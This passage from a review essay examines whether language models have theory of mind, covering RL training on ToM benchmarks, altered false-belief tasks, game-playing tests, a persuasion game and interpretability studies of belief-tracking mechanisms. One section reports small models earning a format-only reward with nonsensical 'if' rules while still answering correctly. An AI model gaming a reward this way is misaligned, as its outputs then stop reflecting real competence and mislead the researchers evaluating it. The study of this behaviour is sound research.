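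OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed. MuMA-ToM contains questions about interactions between several people, shown in video and text. Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each benchmark, using a version that accepts images for the two video benchmarks. They compared SFT on answers alone, GRPO with written reasoning and GRPO without it. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

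| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT | RL without reasoning | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| MMToM-QA | 45.0 | 74.3 | Not reported | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3 | 75.2 | Not reported | 81.1 |

On OpenToM, reinforcement learning outperformed SFT only on second-order questions about location and its consequences (87.7% against 77.3%) and on questions about attitude. Both methods scored 95% on first-order questions. Written reasoning made the largest difference on attitude questions, where reinforcement learning reached 76% with reasoning but only 36% without it, the same as the untrained model.

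Zhong and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lu and colleagues to the data, arguing that when a simple rule gives the answer, SFT learns the rule as well as any other method does. This is plausible, but the two groups also used different learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, Zhong and colleagues did the opposite, and in each study the method with the higher rate did better. Equal rates would not guarantee a fair comparison either, because the best rate differs between methods. But neither group reports searching for the best rate for each method, and the choice of rate could easily account for a few points of difference.

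The untrained model's scores may also be too low. On OpenToM's coarse location questions, it scored about 50%, the same as guessing. On first-order fine location questions, it scored 48%. Sarangi and Salam tested the same untrained model with a chain-of-thought prompt, and it scored 79% on these questions, though on longer stories and a different sample. A better prompt alone would therefore probably have produced some of the 43-point gain on OpenToM.

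### How far the better training transfers

Zhong and colleagues tested transfer at several distances from the training data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM, household stories | The same plots in a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
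| MMToM-QA, apartment | Five new settings, such as outer space | 47.8 | 69.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | 35.3 |

Reinforcement learning transferred better than SFT in every row of the table. Within a benchmark, much of the gain remained when the setting changed or the questions went from first-order to second-order. Scores also held up fairly well when the researchers changed a word, such as "likes" to "dislikes", so that the right answer flipped. On OpenToM, the reinforcement-trained model's score fell by 8 points and the SFT model's by 17. A model that had only memorised which answers go with which plots would have lost far more.

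Little of the gain from training on one benchmark transferred to others. Training on OpenToM raised the OpenToM score by 43 points and the ToMATO score by 3. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is larger, but ExploreToM failed the audit, so a model could improve there by getting better at finding the relevant room or container. Training on ExploreToM lowered the Hi-ToM score (last row), as Sarangi and Salam also found, and the loss is about the same size in both studies.

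The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sarangi and Salam trained on three benchmarks that fail the audit and saw no transfer to OpenToM, while Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM and saw a little transfer to other benchmarks. Nobody has trained on the four benchmarks that passed the audit and tested on FANToM's list questions, which would connect the two results. Nobody has run this experiment above second-order theory of mind either, since Zhong and colleagues found no higher-order data without heavy shortcuts.

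### Making the model write a rule

A model can correctly identify what a character believes and still predict the wrong action. In BigToM's story about Noor, it may answer correctly that she believes the pitcher holds oat milk, but then predict that she will throw the milk away. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap by having models write one conditional sentence before answering, instead of reasoning freely. For example, a model might write that if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will make the latte with it.

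Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained with three methods at the same learning rate, then tested on BigToM, Hi-ToM, ToMi and one type of OpenToM question. Averaged over models and benchmarks, GRPO with rules scored 74.2%. Ordinary GRPO, with free reasoning, scored 67.0%, about the same as the 66.7% for SFT on answers alone.

Most of the rule-writing models' 7-point advantage over the free-reasoning models comes from extra fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned only the rule-writing models, using up to 100 examples per benchmark with rules written by GPT-5-mini. Without this step, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points.

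The reward requires only that the rule contain the word "if" followed by text and that the answer be right, so the small models again earned it with nonsensical rules. In one ToMi story, Noah sees a sweater in a bucket and leaves before someone moves the sweater. The 0.5B model wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket" and then answered correctly that Noah would look in the bucket.

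Oh and colleagues tested transfer by giving GPT-4o-mini each story along with rules from their trained models. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters generally raised its accuracy, and rules from smaller ones lowered it. This tests whether the rules contain useful information about that story, but it can't show that the trained model would do better on a different kind of question. All their other test questions came from the benchmarks they used for training. The Hi-ToM test set may also overlap with the training set, because they split all 1,200 questions, in which each question appears twice, and do not mention keeping the two copies together.

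### Rewards without an answer key

All these experiments need an answer key, and a key is what makes shortcuts possible, since anything that matches it earns the reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, removed it. Their model watches someone act in a simulated home and proposes several hypotheses about the person's goal, each with a probability. The reward is higher if the hypotheses make the observed actions likely:

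reward = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | hypothesis i) + log P(hypothesis i)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to hypothesis i. A planning program or a larger language model estimates how likely the actions would be under each hypothesis and how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several hypotheses.

Suppose a woman takes two plates from a cupboard. The model considers two equally plausible goals, setting the table and loading the dishwasher, and her actions have a probability of 0.4 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Leaving out the plausibility term, which is the same for both, the reward is −0.92 if the model is certain that she is setting the table and also −0.92 if it gives each goal 50%. The reward is highest, at −0.69, when the model gives them 80% and 20%, the correct probabilities given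 the evidence. The reward therefore favours well-judged uncertainty, and it can be calculated without knowing the woman's actual goal.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the inferred goals were good enough to act on. A helper used them to fetch objects for a simulated person in apartments not used in training, and they measured how much faster the person finished. The person was 2.3% faster with goals from the untrained Qwen3-4B and 19.1% faster after the model was trained, compared with 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without the training term that rewards spreading probability across goals, the gain was only 5.2%, because the model settled on one goal too early. In a further trial with 12 real people, the untrained model made them 2.6% faster and the trained model 19.7%.

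The results on multiple-choice questions are harder to interpret. In a simpler grid world, training multiplied accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5. Those questions have two options, so the untrained models must have scored below 48%, worse than guessing. Part of the improvement must come from learning to read the scene or to give a usable answer.

Of all these tests, the household one is the least like a question with an answer key, and the gain carried over to new apartments and real people. But the person's task was always one of five types, such as setting a table or putting food in the fridge, and the prompt listed them. The method also does not cover beliefs about other people's beliefs, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the trained models on false-belief stories.

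## Do higher scores show better tracking of other minds?

Reasoning models do better than non-reasoning models on altered versions of classic tasks, and one reasoning model adapted unusually well to a simple opponent. These results come from small samples and unmatched models, and a program can pass some of the tests without representing anyone's beliefs. In base and instruction-tuned models, researchers have found mechanisms that separate what a character believes from what is true. One of these mechanisms also handles old photographs and copied lists in computer code, so it is not specific to beliefs.

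### Altered versions of classic tasks

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, started from a story that GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%. Ullman then removed Sam's reason to trust the label, but the model hardly changed its answer:

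| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Most of these changes turn a false-belief story into a true-belief story but keep its familiar outline. A model that favours the outdated answer therefore loses points on the changed stories. The same tendency lowers some reasoning models' scores on ToMi's true-belief questions.

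Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A program that gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261 has an average of 99%, but it probably memorised the small ones. The argument works if the failures are systematic, which a single prompt can't establish. For example, Ullman first reported that the transparent bag also changed the model's answer about what Sam loves eating, then traced this to an extra space in the prompt. With the space removed, the model correctly favoured popcorn.

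Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step that models were missing. They took 14 stories about transparent containers, added one piece of information at a time, and ran each version 20 times. Each version had two answer options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Information added | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
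| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite this as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited model of the world and not from an inability to represent beliefs. But the added sentence that helped GPT-4 most comes close to stating the character's belief. Inferring what people know from what they see is part of theory of mind, and with that sentence GPT-4 no longer had to make the inference. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use the character's knowledge once the story supplied it.

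Newer models do better on the classic tests. De Haan and colleagues first gave these tests to four reasoning models and to Claude with its thinking turned off. All five got full marks on first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on second-order ones. The models also got perfect scores on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, but made a few partial errors on sarcasm and double bluffs. These tests are now too easy to show differences between the models.

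They then wrote eight new stories based on Ullman's alterations and reported scores for seven of them, with two questions about each. An answer scored 1 if both the result and the reasoning were correct, 0.5 if it was nearly correct or corrected later, and 0 otherwise. The last column leaves out the two stories that nearly every model failed.

| Model | All 14 questions | The other 10 questions |
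|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Claude, thinking off | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In one of the two hard stories, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. Only GPT-5 scored above zero on this story, with half marks. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Every model scored zero on this one. The intended answer in both is the flower's new location, because Adu can see the flower when he comes back.

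De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because a solver has to picture the scene, but the wording may be a bigger problem. Both stories end with a statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, followed by a question about where he will look. In Ullman's version of the second story, the character looks around the room before the question comes. The new version leaves this out, so a reader could reasonably think the question is about where Adu will look first. The models' zero scores may therefore be due more to the answer key than to the models' abilities.

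Claude earned full marks on the other ten questions with thinking on. With thinking off, it earned full marks on four of them and half marks on six. Thinking raised half marks to full marks but never turned a zero into a success. This pattern fits de Haan and colleagues' view that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new ability.

Some of those half marks may be too high. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking turned off, Claude first answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, then changed its answer when the researchers asked "Why?" De Haan and colleagues think this shows that the model could solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution. Claude may also have taken the question as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

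The six questions on which thinking helped come from only four stories. If thinking made no difference, all four stories would still show a benefit by chance about one time in 16. The result suggests that thinking helps, but four stories are too few to estimate by how much. The experiment also tested only models with reasoning training.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can't assume a language model that predicts a partner's behaviour will also respond to it well. A person who knows that an opponent always plays rock will play paper, but a model may predict rock and still not play paper. They call predicting the behaviour literal theory of mind, and responding to it well functional theory of mind. Most benchmarks test only literal theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls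 the difference between the two a knowing-doing gap.

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, which is how many fewer points a player earned than the best possible play would have. The best play against this partner earns 1 point a round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

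| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 95.6% | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 94.3% | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 96.7% | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 93.7% | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 92.1% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 |

The Llama 2 base models predicted almost every move but played about as well as a random player. If the 70B base model had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. The instruction-tuned chat versions predicted slightly worse at every size and played slightly better, though the differences in play are within the margin of error.

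High accuracy at this kind of prediction is weak evidence that a model understands its partner. After twenty rounds of "Rock", a model only needs to continue the list, which is what pretraining trains it to do. Riemer and colleagues likewise attribute the base models' advantage to their closeness to the original language-modelling objective.

They also tested a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Besides rock, paper, scissors, it played the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Some partners always made the same move, while others played tit-for-tat, responding to the model's earlier moves.

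| Game and partner | Moves predicted | Model's regret | Learning program's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors, fixed | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, tit-for-tat | 38.6% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Battle of the sexes, fixed | 97.2% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Battle of the sexes, tit-for-tat | 94.5% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | 83.1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 88.9% | 4.79 | 0.25 |

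Against fixed partners, this model adapted better than any other language model in the study, but good play and accurate prediction did not always go together. In rock, paper, scissors, it played almost perfectly while predicting fewer than two thirds of its partner's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, it predicted 89% of the moves but played very poorly. Riemer and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may weaken prediction, but they didn't test the Qwen model this one was built from, so the cause remains unknown.

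These games are a doubtful measure of theory of mind. The learning program keeps a table of which moves have worked and does not represent anyone's thoughts, yet it outplayed almost every language model. In a further test, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B Instruct its partner's next move in advance, but the model's regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.24, three times the learning program's. Choosing paper when you know that rock is coming requires no insight into another mind, so these models' poor play is partly a failure to turn information into a good move. The results do show that a high score on prediction questions is a poor guide to how a model will act.

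### Finding out what someone thinks

Persuasion demands more theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get a scripted target to choose one of three proposals. The target lacks four facts about the proposals. The persuader can't lie and has to reveal two of these facts while withholding others that would make a rival proposal look better. Which facts will work depends on what the target wants and already knows.

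In a persuasion game run by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of the time when the game displayed the target's preferences and knowledge, while people won 22%. When the game hid this information, the persuader had to ask the target, who would answer truthfully. People then won 29% of their games, while o1-preview did not reliably beat the 10% that the researchers had set as chance. People asked for everything they needed in about 40% of games, while no language model in the study, including R1 and GPT-4o, did so in more than 23%.

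The reasoning model was therefore very good at using information about another's mind but poor at seeking it out. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Theory*, argue that benchmarks miss this kind of failure because they test whether a solver draws the right inference about other minds, but skip the earlier step of deciding whether a situation calls for thinking about them, and how deeply. A solver asked "Where will Sally look for the ball?" doesn't have to make that decision. Telling o1-preview to ask about the target's views might have removed much of its deficit, since the target was so forthcoming.

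The more recent *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tests models on the same problems as actions and as questions. In the action version, a model moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms until each character holds a specified belief. In the question version, it reads a story in which this has already happened and says who believes what. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing a false-belief task were about an eighth as high in the action version as in the question version. With that ratio, a model that passed half of the tasks by acting would pass about 89% of them as questions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions.

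GPT-5's result shows that the gap between answering and acting can close, at least in a small simulated world where the model controls everyone's movements. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a code-guessing game in which the other players make their own choices, and players have to consider what teammates and opponents know. The language models it tested did worse than people and worse than simple programs that compare the meanings of words.

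### Do a model's answers fit together?

A person with a working theory of mind uses the same assumptions to predict actions and to explain them. If you expect Jason to cross a room only when he thinks the nearer box holds nothing he likes, you can infer that he thinks this when you see him cross. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's answers fit together in this way. They required its assumptions to form a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, even if those assumptions differed from a person's.

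In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for all 243 combinations of the containers' contents, his beliefs about them and his fruit preference. Its predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and effort. This was an easy test because that model picks the box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o also identified some of the cases in which Jason should walk to the basket.

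The second setting, which has the same logical structure, puts the character at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be action, romance or both. A system with one general model of behaviour should give matching answers in both settings. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings |
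|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, given the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, given the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's predictions with its explanations inside each setting. For every action, they calculated which mental states the model's own predictions implied, using Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

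They compared the result with the mental states that GPT-4o named when asked directly. In a more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had named and tested whether it would predict the action that state was supposed to explain. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings, which resembles its low All score on FANToM.

Some of the mismatch between settings could be reasonable. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is much more inconvenient than walking 50 steps for an orange, so a sensible person might also predict different behaviour. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately avoided using people as the standard, so there is no way to tell how far 0.48 is from a human result. But differences in inconvenience can't explain the contradictions within a single setting, which are the stronger evidence.

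GPT-4o also had to answer at once, because the researchers read its predictions from the probabilities of the next word. A chain of thought might have made its answers more consistent. The researchers expect other models to fail too, but they tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have published results of the same test for a reasoning model, or for a base model and its tuned version, although the test would suit that comparison well.

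### Looking inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show how a model reaches an answer, so two groups have changed parts of a model's internal state as it processed a story and then checked how the changes affected its answer.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They studied its 1,920 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on one street, and its owner later drives it to another. The method works as follows:

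1. The researchers write two versions of the story. In the first, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has left. In the second, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. Alice would look on Elm Avenue in both.
2. They run the model on the first version and record the output of one attention head at the last word.
3. They run it on the second version, replace that head's output with the recording and leave everything else alone.
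4. They measure how far the model's preference shifts from Elm Avenue towards Juniper Lane.
5. They repeat this for every head and for many pairs of stories.

The right answer is the same in both versions, so a head that carried only the answer would have no effect. A head that signals that Alice's information is out of date should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second version, which is not the correct answer in either version. Sahin and colleagues found a group of heads that did this, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48 layers. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer itself.

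They then replaced Alice with a camera. A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the truck is in the photograph. In a third version, the model read Python code in which one variable either keeps a copy of a list's old contents or changes along with the list. Mostly the same heads mattered in all three versions. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for code.

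Sahin and colleagues used the photograph stories to calculate how the heads' outputs differ when a record is out of date, then added this difference while the model processed the story about Alice. This shifted the model's preference by 23.2 logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference calculated from belief stories shifted it by 20.9, and the one from code by 15.6. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, so the three tasks share the mechanism but do not use it identically. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph questions, and 36% of the code signal's effect on code.

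The heads that Sahin and colleagues found respond to whether Alice saw the move. This makes their signal more informative than the "think" direction in OLMo 2, which favours the old location regardless of what the character saw.

Steele and colleagues reached a related result with very short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They used an automated search to find small parts of the model's internal state that control the answer, and identified two with different functions. One stores a colour. Swapping it with the same part from another text affected answers about reality roughly 90% as strongly as answers about belief, so it does not mark the colour as something Anna believes.

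The other part, which they call a router, selects whose version of events the answer will follow. To test it, they copied it from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour into a case where the model was about to give the cup's real colour, red. The model now answered blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the colour of the other object, so the copied part had changed only which version the model used. When the researchers deleted the belief router from OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Deleting the reality router or a random part of the same size barely changed that accuracy.

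These routers were present in base versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2. So the models can separate belief from reality, at least in the simplest way, before any post-training, which fits the evidence that instruction tuning makes an existing ability easier to use. Tuning may still change how a model infers unstated beliefs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the internal parts that handle stated and inferred beliefs overlapped less symmetrically than in the base models, but the tuned version of OLMo 2 showed no such change. Neither group examined a reasoning model.

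### Does a general mechanism count against theory of mind?

Psychologists introduced false photographs as a comparison for false beliefs because both pose the same logical problem, but a photograph doesn't involve a mind. Sahin and colleagues note that the right temporoparietal junction in the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers dispute what this means. If people have mechanisms specifically for reasoning about minds, and Qwen processes Alice's belief the same way it processes a camera's photograph, the model may be passing the Sally-Anne test without using theory of mind.

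Unlike a photograph, which stays as it was, a person can learn by hearing news, looking through glass or drawing conclusions, and she acts on what she wants. A system that only flags records as out of date would do well on standard false-belief questions but badly on Ullman's transparent-bag question. It would also lack the link between beliefs, desires and actions that Muchovej and colleagues consider the defining feature of theory of mind.

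However, general parts can make up a specific ability. Someone who multiplies by repeated addition is still multiplying. Riemer and colleagues argue that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by the method, in which case it doesn't matter whether the model uses the same machinery for other tasks. In addition, the model can't signal that Alice's information is out of date without registering what she saw. In Steele and colleagues' stories, changing which painter a character could see changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The computation that turns what she saw into what she believes may be specific to reasoning about people even if the later steps are not, and Sahin and colleagues say their results do not rule this out.

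The second view is more convincing about the mechanism. A model that uses the same parts for beliefs and photographs may still track other minds, but this overlap limits what a high score on simple false-belief questions can show, since the ability to handle outdated information of any kind may be enough to answer them. A better test uses stories in which a person's belief would differ from what a photograph shows. Sahin and colleagues propose one in which a character sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is back in its old place. A photograph taken after the move would still show the new location, but the character, if she trusts the speaker, would believe the object is in the old one.
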